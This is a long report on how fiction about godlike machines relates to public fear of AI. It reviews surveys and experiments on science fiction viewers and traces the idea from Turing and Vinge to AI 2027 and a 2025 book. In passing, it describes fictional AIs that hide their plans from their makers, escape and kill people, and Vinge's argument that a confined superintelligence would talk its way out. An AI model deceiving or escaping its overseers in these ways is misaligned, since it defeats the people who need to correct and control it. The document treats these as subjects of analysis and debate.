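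In an interview published in 1991, Jack Williamson said he wrote "With Folded Hands" just after the Second World War, when people had begun to worry about the atomic bomb and what other well-meant inventions might do. He realised much later that the story's emotional force probably came from his early childhood on a remote ranch, where adults who loved him had protected him from everything. He couldn't hate them for it, and Underhill has the same difficulty with the humanoids.

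Many of these stories are also about something other than AI. *Colossus* is about nuclear command, *Person of Interest* is about government surveillance, and *Mrs. Davis* is partly about companies that will do anything to keep a customer's attention. AM appears as a burning bush, and Ellison may have been criticizing God more than computers.

Something similar happens in public debates about real technology. The Royal Society describes how genetically modified crops became a "lightning rod" for worries about globalisation, corporate power and the legacy of colonialism. Some of the fear of AI may also come from wider worries like these. In the 2019 British survey, 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and one asked, "Who is going to ask me?" When they explained their answers, they complained about companies that would go ahead regardless and politicians who never listen,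 but hardly blamed machines.

A story can express fear of AI and fear of governments or companies at the same time. These fears overlap because governments and companies now use AI to do things people already feared from them. NatCen, a British social research organisation, found that concern about the use of AI to assess welfare eligibility rose from 44% in 2022/23 to 59% in 2024/25. A claimant who fears that system fears both the state and the software, and has no reason to separate them. NatCen also found that 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39% of the general population. The machine gods in fiction watch everyone equally, so they represent that fear poorly.

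Writers kept telling stories about godlike computers after the Cold War ended, but gave the computer a surveillance network and later an app. This suggests that it never stood only for nuclear command. AI may always have been the real subject, with only the setting changing. But it could equally be that people fear any power they can't overrule, and that writers keep finding new examples of such power.

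Asimov preferred a more general explanation, according to an Aberystwyth University page on technology. He thought people have always feared powerful forces beyond their control, such as storms, floods and earthquakes, and have turned those fears into myths. On this view, a machine god is frightening for much the same reason as the weather gods it resembles, and people had this fear thousands of years before computers existed.

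A popular story about a machine god is good evidence that its audience can imagine such a power and find it believable while the story lasts. It is weak evidence that they expect AI to become a god, and it can't show whether they fear that more than losing their jobs.

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, talked to the Associated Press for its story about the October poll. He brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said people relate to it. But he worried most about self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night, doing his job. He said of AI in general, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

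## Whether the stories change what people think of AI

When the Associated Press asked Ron Theusch about AI, he brought up *The Terminator*. The film may have made him more afraid of self-driving trucks, or he may have already been afraid of them and picked a film the reporter would know. We can't tell which from opinion polls. Researchers have tried to find out by showing people films and pictures, following up with the same viewers months later, and asking students to describe the future.

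### Three theories and what they predict

*Cultivation* is the theory that long exposure to a medium's usual portrayals moves people's beliefs towards them. The communication researcher George Gerbner developed it in the 1970s, when he argued that people who watched a lot of television came to see the world as more violent than it was. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that people who have watched science fiction for years will have different beliefs about AI from people who have watched none, and that a single film will make little difference. How their beliefs differ depends on the genre's usual portrayal of AI. Science fiction includes Skynet, the defence computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, but also Data, the polite android in *Star Trek*.

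The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock argued in 2000 that *narrative transportation*, or absorption in a story, lowers people's resistance to what the story implies, because someone busy following a plot doesn't stop to argue with it. On this theory, a single film can change a person's mind, and the most absorbed viewers should be influenced most.

The third theory is that people fear AI more when a murderous computer comes easily to mind, which can happen without watching a film. In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example. If this applies to murderous computers, mentioning one just before a question about AI should make the answers more fearful, and the effect should wear off once people think about something else.

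### Reminding people of the films

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to scare the public. In a 2018 paper, which they summarised for Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction has this effect. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered the question about films and series first, to remind them of science fiction before they gave their views on the weapons. The study also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" made a difference.

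Neither the phrase nor the reminder changed the opinions of the sample as a whole. An earlier survey by Carpenter found that support for a campaign against the weapons stayed the same whatever she called it. Only a few of the Americans who opposed the weapons mentioned science fiction when they explained why.

Science fiction fans, however, were more opposed to the weapons than people who had seen fewer of the films, and the difference was larger among those who had just answered the question about films. Young and Carpenter assigned that question at random, so it probably did cause the extra opposition. They couldn't assign people at random to be fans, so fans may have had reasons other than the films for opposing the weapons.

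This partly supports the theory about vivid examples. A reminder can work only on people who have something to remember, but nearly everybody has heard of the Terminator, so the reminder should have affected more people than just the keenest fans.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment from March 2020 in which 1,936 American adults received a short definition of AI. Some people saw no pictures, and others saw either Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, two friendly household robots, or two film villains. The villains were Skynet, represented by its logo and a Terminator robot, and Ultron, an AI that attacks humanity in a 2015 Marvel film. Some people also read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some that it could "spell the end of humanity", some both and some neither. Everybody then rated their support for AI from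 0 to 4.

The pictures made no difference by themselves but mattered a little in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the villains and read the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the voice assistants and read the hopeful sentence. These combinations accounted for about 1% of the variation in people's answers. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may have needed the text to know what to conclude from a picture. The experiment also can't test transportation, because a logo and a robot aren't a story.

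### The same people six months later

In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,205 of the same 1,936 people again in the autumn of 2020 to see whose support for AI had changed. The amount of science fiction people watched made no overall difference. This is a weak test of cultivation, because six months is short compared with the decades many of these people had already spent watching television.

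Viewing was, however, associated with a change in support among people with certain other habits. The table shows the support that the researchers' model predicts for the autumn, on the same scale of 0 to 4.

| Other habit | Rarely or never watches science fiction | Watches it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't follow technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows technology news regularly | 2.30 | 2.89 |
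| Doesn't talk about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about technology regularly | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Fans who followed the news, which was mostly positive about AI at the time, became more favourable to AI. In a sample of 114 stories from large American news organisations, 55% presented AI as progress and 33% as a danger. Fans who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues became less favourable. Brewer and colleagues guess that this is because frightening films make better conversation than friendly ones. That is plausible, but nobody recorded the conversations.

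Many people both read about technology and talk about it, and for them the two patterns pull in opposite directions. In the published model, the difference in support that goes with each step up the scale of science fiction viewing is

0.02 + 0.06 × *news* − 0.09 × *talk*,

where *news* and *talk* run from 0 (rarely) to 3 (nearly every day). The large gaps in the table seem to describe people who have one habit without the other. For someone with average habits, about 1.6 for news and 1.15 for talk, the sum is 0.01, which is practically nothing. Someone who does all three nearly every day would end up about a fifth of a point less favourable than a similar person who never watches science fiction.

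In March the researchers had also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction and 13% described AI as a danger, including 56 people, or 3% of the sample, who mentioned a takeover or the end of the world. People who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention it but no more likely to describe AI as a danger. People who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI as a danger.

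The public was still more negative about AI than the news coverage was, since only 9% described AI as progress. Something other than the news must have contributed to this, but the amount of science fiction people watched doesn't explain it.

### Films with robots in them

People who know more films about robots tend to like robots more. Penn State's *Hooray Hollywood robots* describes a study in which older adults who could recall more robots from films had more positive attitudes to them, even when the robots they recalled were unfriendly. *The Terminator* was among the films they recalled most often. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* reports a similar preliminary result from a London cinema event and an online survey in 2010.

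People who remembered the Terminator should have been more nervous if vivid examples of dangerous machines made people afraid. But people who like robots probably watch more films about them and remember them better. The Penn State sample also seems to have left out anyone who couldn't name a film. *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds*, in Mental Floss, reports that participants could list up to three films, and that 160 named one, 129 named two and 90 named three. Those groups add up to all 379 participants.

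Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, avoided this problem by assigning films at random. They showed 29 students *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. Another 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. Both groups then answered questions about robots that care for old people, and answered most of them again about sixteen days later.

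The film about the robot gave students a much clearer idea of what such robots could do. They scored a full point higher than the other group on a five-point scale, and the gap was almost as large two weeks later. But they were hardly more willing to use one, scoring only 0.16 points higher at first and 0.12 later, and either difference could easily be due to chance.

Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect of the film. Students with a clearer idea of the robots more often felt that using them fitted their own principles, and students who felt this were more willing to use them. Only the first step, from the film to the clearer idea, was tested by assigning films at random. Some students may already have liked robots, which could explain the other steps. The researchers also point out that a clearer idea of a technology could put some people off it, which might explain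 why the overall effect was so small.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. With about 28 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is a lot to ask of one film. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, researchers need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 390

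people in each group.

The students found the two films equally absorbing, and those who were more absorbed didn't respond differently from the others. This counts against transportation, though again the sample was small. Science fiction may also be less likely to change beliefs this way. Appel and colleagues describe experiments by David Rapp and others in which people used information from a story to answer questions about the real world, but did so less when the story was fantastical.

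People may think less of a robot if they believe it is fictional. In her thesis, Stanislava Naneva reports an experiment in which people saw identical robots, but some thought the robots were real and others thought they were fictional. Those who thought the robots were real reported more positive attitudes to them and to robots in general. A measure of implicit attitudes, which people find harder to control, showed no such difference.

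### Fans have stronger opinions both ways

*Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2022 survey of 1,035 Americans about programs that generate images. People who watched science fiction nearly every day supported AI art about 0.4 points more, on a scale from 0 to 4, than people who rarely watched any. They were also more convinced, by about 0.2 points, that the programs would take artists' jobs and steal their styles. These views are compatible, since somebody can enjoy a picture and still think an artist should have had the work.

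Before answering, some people saw a tweet from an artist who was "extremely concerned" about an image generator. The tweet lowered support for AI art by an average of 0.28 points compared with seeing no tweet, and by more among people who watched more science fiction. In Young and Carpenter's experiment, a prompt about the dangers of technology also had the most effect on fans.

Fans can also be enthusiastic about technologies that the genre often treats as horrifying. One is uploading human minds to a computer, which is close to what Prime Intellect does to everybody in the Change. The television series *Black Mirror* has shown a man who keeps copied minds as servants, and another copy being electrocuted repeatedly. Yet in a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, people who watched more science fiction were more in favour of developing the technology. Those who felt more absorbed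 in what they watched were slightly more likely to think uploading would happen, but no more likely to support it.

A simple explanation for much of this is that people interested in technology watch more science fiction and have stronger opinions about all kinds of technology. They have thought about it more, so they see both the attractions and the dangers.

### The imagination gap

Asking people whether they support AI may not reveal how films affect what they imagine. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom was studying science or engineering. They held half of the interviews in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other half in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, whether or not either was likely. In another part of the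 interview, they asked what the student expected to happen.

The students easily described the bad future, with civil wars between humans and robots, dictatorships run by machines, and people sitting at home all day with nothing useful to do, as in the film *WALL-E*. About a third of them at some point just named a film, as one student did with "Like the Matrix!", and trusted the interviewer to know it.

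Students described good futures more briefly and vaguely than bad ones. Healthcare and education would be better, and robots would wash the dishes. The few hopeful films they mentioned were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*, although the AI in *Her*, Samantha, leaves her owner at the end. Some students borrowed from the pleasant opening scenes of other films in which everything later goes wrong.

People can describe a bad future with AI much more easily than a good one, a difference Vicsek and Pinter call the *imagination gap*. It exists because films, and the jokes and conversations about them, provide ready-made plots for disaster and very few for success.

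Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted, though only 15 said they liked it. One man said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight students said science fiction hadn't influenced them, though seven of those eight had mentioned it.

Yet they rarely took the films as forecasts. Only two of the 60 thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Most of the rest thought it exaggerates a real problem, and they tended to put the disasters 100 or 200 years away. A few found the films so relentlessly negative that they had become more hopeful about AI in reaction.

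People can imagine a future without expecting it, which helps to explain why films often come up in conversation about AI but make little difference to survey answers. The Budapest students could describe a robot uprising in detail, but they still expected everyday improvements such as better vacuum cleaners.

Vicsek and Pinter think the gap matters politically, because people can't easily debate or work towards a future they can't picture. They also worry that the idea of a far-off uprising distracts people from nearer problems, such as biased software and lost jobs, and that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. They recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and works backwards to find the steps that would lead there.

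The interviews show that these students had an imagination gap, but not that films created it. People may find it hard to describe a good future on any subject because, as one student pointed out, trouble makes a better story. Researchers could test this by asking students about the future of farming or dentistry, which have fewer famous villains in fiction. If students described bad futures just as readily for those subjects, there would be less reason to blame science fiction for the gap.

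### When people know little else

The students in the later interviews relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought ChatGPT's fluency made the films more believable, while others thought using a chatbot showed how exaggerated the films were.

Two persuasion experiments that didn't use films also suggest that people are easiest to persuade when a subject is new to them. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested personalised simulations of distant risks, one involving science funding and the other satellite security. Compared with an ordinary written scenario, the simulation shifted attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. Both risks felt closer to people afterwards, despite the much smaller shift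 in attitudes on science funding, so making a danger vivid doesn't reliably change what people want done about it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people who attended an event at Harvard University about the danger that advanced AI poses to human survival. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The exact figures deserve little weight because these people had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and Soares works for an institute that campaigns on this danger.

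If the same is true of fiction, films probably influenced opinions of AI more when hardly anybody had used it, and a film released today has to compete with the news and the chatbot on the viewer's phone. But most studies of films and AI began after 2010, when probably few adults in rich countries had never come across the idea of a dangerous computer.

### Why surveys can't settle it

Many of these results are correlations, and a correlation between watching science fiction and having an opinion about AI can arise even if the films have no effect at all. Suppose that half of a population are technology enthusiasts. Of the enthusiasts, 60% watch science fiction and 70% support AI. Of everybody else, 20% watch it and 40% support AI. Within each group, viewers and non-viewers have exactly the same opinions. Support among all viewers is then

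(0.30 × 70% + 0.10 × 40%) ÷ 0.40 = 62.5%,

while support among non-viewers is 50%. A survey would find a gap of 12.5 points, and someone could easily conclude that the films had caused it.

Researchers can allow for enthusiasm if they measure it, but they can't measure everything that makes people choose one film over another. Interviewing the same people twice, as Brewer and colleagues did, helps show whether the viewing or the opinions came first, but it doesn't rule out another difference between fans and non-fans that affects how their opinions change.

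Surveys can also miss a real effect. A man who has never seen *The Terminator* but knows the plot from jokes has still been exposed to it. If these stories have made everybody a little more afraid of AI, heavy viewers and non-viewers may be about equally afraid, and comparing them would not reveal the effect. Experiments have a similar problem, since a student who has already seen twenty films about dangerous computers may not learn much from another.

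### Nobody has tested the machine god

None of these studies was designed to test how stories about machine gods affect people. They covered autonomous weapons, image generators, mind uploading, household robots or AI in general. Bingaman and colleagues came closest by using the villains Skynet and Ultron, which are AIs that escape human control. But participants may have been reacting to the robot beside Skynet's logo, and the researchers asked only whether they supported AI, not whether they thought anyone could stop it.

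The evidence suggests that films give people, including those who never watch them, names and pictures for the dangers of AI. Fans seem to respond more strongly than others to some reminders and warnings. There is no good evidence that one film, or a reminder of one, makes the average person more afraid of AI. It is still unclear whether a lifetime of such films does.

Researchers may also be asking about the wrong effects. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) found in three experiments that dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but found no evidence that it reduced their trust in politics. The experiments weren't about AI, but a survey of trust alone would have missed the effect.

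In a proper test, researchers could assign about 400 people to watch *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, 400 to watch a film in which a general seizes the same missiles, and 400 to watch a romantic comedy. Months later, the researchers would ask everyone whether people will still be able to switch off AI systems in twenty years. If the film about the general changed viewers' answers as much as *Colossus* did, then *Colossus* would have made viewers fear unchecked power rather than AI.

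*The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes putting people into simulations of future technologies to study how they behave as well as what they say. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to know whether people would behave the same way in the real future. This is especially hard with a machine god, because everyone in the simulation would know that the researchers could switch it off.

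## How the image of a godlike machine entered the debate over AI risk

Almost none of the participants in these experiments had any influence over AI. A story could matter far more if it changed the mind of a leading researcher or a president, but nobody can run a randomized experiment in which hundreds of such people watch *Colossus*. Historians instead have to look for influential people who said they took something from fiction, as Alan Turing did within a few years of the first electronic computers.

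### Turing on the radio

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) told listeners to the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society* that intellectuals would oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs. He said the machines would never die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. *Irony with a Point*, a paper on Turing's views, reports his conclusion that people would probably lose control to the machines eventually, an idea he credited to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

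Readers disagree about how seriously Turing meant this. Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* reads it as mockery of people who predicted doom, and takes his reference to Butler's satire as a sign that he was joking. Newspapers of the time made such predictions, warning that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control", and the press found one of Turing's own computers nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. Turing also joked that the pig or the rat might supersede us, and he called the danger from machines "remote".

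Turing sounded less relaxed in another 1951 broadcast, "Can Digital Computers Think?", where he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and said it could certainly give people anxiety. He had said that nobody worries about the pig and the rat because people have lived with both for a long time without either getting much cleverer. His reference to Butler doesn't settle how worried he was, since Butler was joking and arguing at the same time.

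Ideas also went from scientists to storytellers. I. J. Good published his argument about an intelligence explosion in 1965 and then advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky also advised Kubrick. In the novel that Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside the film, "Minsky and Good" make HAL possible by discovering in the 1980s how to grow artificial neural networks.

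People who worry about AI often mention HAL because it behaves so much like the machines in their arguments. HAL resembles those machines partly because Kubrick consulted people who made such arguments, so the resemblance isn't independent support for the arguments.

### A novelist at a NASA symposium

Vernor Vinge wrote both fiction about godlike machines and arguments about the risk of AI. His bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, describes a 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He used that name for the point at which superhuman intelligence ends the human era. Ten years later he presented the idea at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if the Singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030.

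Nine of the thirty sources in Vinge's list are works of fiction, and he wrote two of them himself. He mostly uses them as illustrations. He takes his example of a law against thinking machines from Frank Herbert's *Dune*, but he expects such laws to fail because any country that obeyed one would lose out to its competitors. He bases his forecast that the machines will arrive on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He offers less evidence about how fast everything will change afterwards. He compares the change to the rise of humankind and cites Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", where it takes hours.

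Vinge also argued that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would live through a year in about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge thought that a prisoner with this much time would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to free the prisoner.

The difference in speed also puts the prisoner at a disadvantage. If the masters take a minute to answer a question, the prisoner waits nearly two years for the reply, so it has a long time to plan but very few chances to find out whether the plan is working.

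Vinge thought that building rules like Asimov's into the machine wouldn't help, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals. He still liked the idea of a machine bound by such rules, which would give people a universe "filled with benevolent gods", and said he might wish to become one of them. He ended with the physicist Freeman Dyson's definition of God as what mind becomes when it is too large for us to comprehend, which a machine could meet without being good or even very powerful.

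### Demons and gods

In October 2014 Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with artificial intelligence "we are summoning the demon". He was referring to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and can't. The comparison fits the overconfident maker well but the machine badly, because a demon is wicked before anyone summons it, while most researchers worry about a machine that is indifferent to people.

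In April 2023, the Financial Times published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay by Ian Hogarth, who had invested in more than fifty AI companies. Hogarth preferred "God-like AI" to the usual term, AGI (artificial general intelligence), and according to Futurism he thought a three-letter acronym failed to convey "the enormity" of the technology. He defined God-like AI as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world around it. The definition depends on the word "superintelligent", since some animals also learn by themselves, understand their surroundings and change them.

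Hogarth said that no such machine existed yet. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) quotes his warning that it could be "a force beyond our control or understanding", which is close to what this report means by a machine god. But much of his complaint was that a few private companies could make decisions affecting every life on Earth without democratic oversight. He thought this deeply wrong, and someone could agree with him without expecting AI to become godlike.

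Hogarth also understood why "evangelists of God-like AI" want to believe in it. His younger sister, a doctor, had died of a brain tumour in 2015 while the family hoped for a new treatment. The word "God" appeals to people who want a miracle as well as to people who fear a tyrant, and a company looking for investors may welcome it. Two months after the essay, the British government put him in charge of its new taskforce on advanced AI.

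### Stories that are meant to persuade

Some people worried about AI have also written stories of their own. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, which describes the near future month by month. An invented company called OpenBrain uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. When its researchers find signs that a system called Agent-4 is working against them, a committee has to decide whether to carry on. In one ending the committee carries on, and the machines later kill nearly everybody with biological weapons. In the other it slows down and people keep control, although a small group holds most of that control.

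Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put a story in the middle of their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the story, an AI called Sable hides its plans from the company that made it, escapes, and spreads a disease that leaves the survivors dependent on AI.

Unlike Brown's machine, Agent-4 and Sable conceal what they are doing, which seems all the more believable since the attack on Hugging Face.

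A detailed story is easier to believe than a vague warning, but every added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. Suppose that a story has ten steps, and that each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.8^10 ≈ 11%.

The ending may still be likely, because there may be other ways to reach it. If there were twenty separate routes to the same disaster, each with only a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of them happened would be

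1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about chess. A beginner who plays a strong chess program can predict that it will win, but not which moves it will make. The beginner can be confident of the result because thousands of earlier games show that the program is stronger, but nobody has such a record for a superintelligence. The story of Sable can't show that the machine would be stronger than people or that it would want something that harms them, so the book's other chapters have to show both.

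Writing a scenario forces people to commit to specific claims. Anyone can compare the dated claims in *AI 2027* with what happened, which is impossible with a warning that things may go badly at some point. But 2027 wasn't the best guess of everyone who wrote the scenario, so the title made them sound surer than they were.

### The President watches a film

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required leading developers to share the results of safety tests with the government, and also covered the labelling of AI-generated material, privacy, civil rights and workers' rights. The Associated Press reported the same day that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, the first film about the Entity, one weekend at Camp David.

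The source was Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched the film with Biden. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quotes Reed as saying that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The remark sounds like a joke, and it leaves open whether Biden was worried before he saw the film.

Biden had certainly heard a good deal about AI by then or soon afterwards. Boak and O'Brien describe months of meetings before officials drafted the order. His Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, and so did his science advisers. He saw fake pictures of himself and his dog, and learned that software could imitate a voice from a three-second recording. In June, before the film opened, he told a group of campaigners in San Francisco to take as long as they needed.

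Two days after the signing, Fortune published *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order* (Hagy and Jones, 2023). The "key factor" was the film, and the only evidence given was Reed's remark to the Associated Press. Hagy and Jones also reported that the order had been months in the making, that Biden was alarmed before he saw the film, and that nobody had said when he saw it. No source shows that the film caused the order or changed anything in it.

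Evidence of that kind does exist for Ronald Reagan. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer that nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later, Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether anything like it could happen. The general came back a week later and said the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. The review that followed led to a presidential directive on computer security in 1984. Even in this case, the film only prompted the question, and officials had to establish that the danger was real.

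Nobody has described Biden asking a question like Reagan's. The film also covered some of the same ground as his briefings, which included fake voices like those the Entity produces. Boak and O'Brien trace the order's emphasis on labelling to Biden's worry about false images and sounds, which he could have had without seeing the film.

### Religion in disguise

Critics have used the resemblance to fiction and religion as a reason to dismiss the subject. *Big bang, low bar*, a defence of taking the risk seriously, cites a 2023 Washington Post article reporting that critics thought claims about AI catastrophe "sound closer to a religion than research". An older insult, "the Rapture of the Nerds", compares the singularity to the moment when some Christians expect Jesus to take believers up to heaven.

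In a humorous 2016 talk called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski compared fear of superintelligence to the beliefs of a cult. He argued that if people in robes who live together in a remote compound bring you a theory you can't refute, you would still be right to keep away from them. He saw similar warning signs in people who fear superintelligence, such as their belief that a small group of clever programmers must save the world.

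This reasoning makes some sense. Most predictions of the end of the world have come from groups with a strong need to believe them, and every prediction whose date has passed has been wrong. Someone who can't follow the technical argument may be right to consider who is making it.

The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci made the comparison in more detail in *Apocalyptic AI: Visions of Heaven in Robotics, Artificial Intelligence, and Virtual Reality* (2010). He found the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In both kinds of writing, believers feel out of place in a corrupt world and expect to leave it soon for a perfect one, in new and better bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the new world is digital. As the subtitle suggests, Geraci was mainly describing a promise of heaven, so his comparison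 is a stronger criticism of people who expect AI to make them immortal than of people who want to be able to switch it off.

An idea's origin can be a reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't settle whether the idea is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had expanded from a single point, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked his theory because it sounded like Genesis. In the 1960s astronomers detected the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and most of the doubters accepted the theory.

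Eden complains that critics sometimes attack the plots of films instead of the researchers' hypotheses, and that some have attributed those plots to writers who had taken care to reject them. The researchers are partly to blame. When Stephen Hawking and three other scientists warned about AI in a newspaper in 2014, they began with *Transcendence*, a film then in cinemas in which Johnny Depp's character becomes a computer.

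A reader who finds the religious resemblance suspicious still has to decide how much to discount the risk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. If the reader distrusts these researchers enough to divide their estimate by ten, the remaining risk is 0.5%, or one chance in 200, which few people would accept when boarding a plane.

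Cegłowski could reply that the 5% was only a guess, and that this arithmetic would have us prepare for any prophecy that someone gave a probability. That reply is fair if the number is the only reason to prepare. But he also made a more useful argument, which is about the machine itself and doesn't depend on what anybody is wearing. He said that Einstein, though strong as well as brilliant, couldn't have got an unwilling cat into a carrier. One answer is that people, unlike cats, follow instructions.

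### The worried can't use stories either

In 2007 Yudkowsky, already one of the best-known people warning about AI, criticised others on his side for using fictional evidence, which means treating the events of a story as if somebody had observed them. When someone brings up *The Terminator* in a discussion of AI, the others argue about whether AI will be like the film instead of considering other possibilities, even though nobody believes the story happened. Saying that AI will be nothing like the film has much the same effect.

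Yudkowsky distrusts even careful writers because a novelist has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster can give several and a probability for each. He imagined a novelist trying to give probabilities too, with a hero who creeps onto an alien spacecraft carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a mysterious black discus with 45%. Novelists also choose what will please readers, and have no reason to choose what is likely.

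Comforting stories aren't evidence about real AI either. The Culture's Minds don't show that powerful machines will be kind, and Asimov's Three Laws don't show that three rules could make a robot safe.

A story can still show that something is possible. If an engineer says that a machine told to keep people from harm couldn't hurt anybody, Williamson's humanoids are a good counterexample, because they reveal a gap in the instruction. The counterexample works even though Williamson made them up, but it isn't evidence of how often real machines will cause harm this way.

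Yudkowsky's own story about Sable has to meet the same standard. It is fair as an example of how an AI might escape, but it becomes fictional evidence if a reader finishes it feeling that escape is more likely and can't name an argument that changed her mind. Vivid examples can also make people worry about the wrong danger. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* quotes a humanities scholar who admired the "wonderful stories" in books on AI by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom. The scholar thought the stories made superintelligence very easy to talk about, but said the greatest risk might lie elsewhere.

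### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Fiction* that stories about conscious machines are dramas about people. She says that anyone who takes them literally will misjudge what AI can do now and overlook the governments and companies that use it to score, watch and manipulate people. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a similar complaint about researchers and told them to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

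In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reply that AI safety doesn't require choosing between present and future systems, and that work on future ones may help with present ones. They sort the sceptics' arguments by the mistake each supposedly makes, so they were unlikely to find that the sceptics had a point. Their reply may be too quick. Work on the two problems can overlap, but ministers have limited time, and attention to extinction leaves less of it for biased software.

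Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI as a threat to human existence distract the public from its current harms. In three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about the existential threat. Others read about current harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real news that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that they differed in content more than in tone.

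The table shows how much the headlines about extinction changed people's ratings compared with the control group. An empty cell means that Hoes and Gilardi report no comparable result.

| What people rated | February, 3,000 people | May, 3,000 people | June, 4,800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
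| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms, if they happen (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the numbers in the last three rows is negative, whereas all of them would be if the headlines had distracted people. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all of these were false, about three would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and it didn't appear again in the larger experiment in June. The rises in the first row remained significant after the correction, as did the rise of 0.18 in February.

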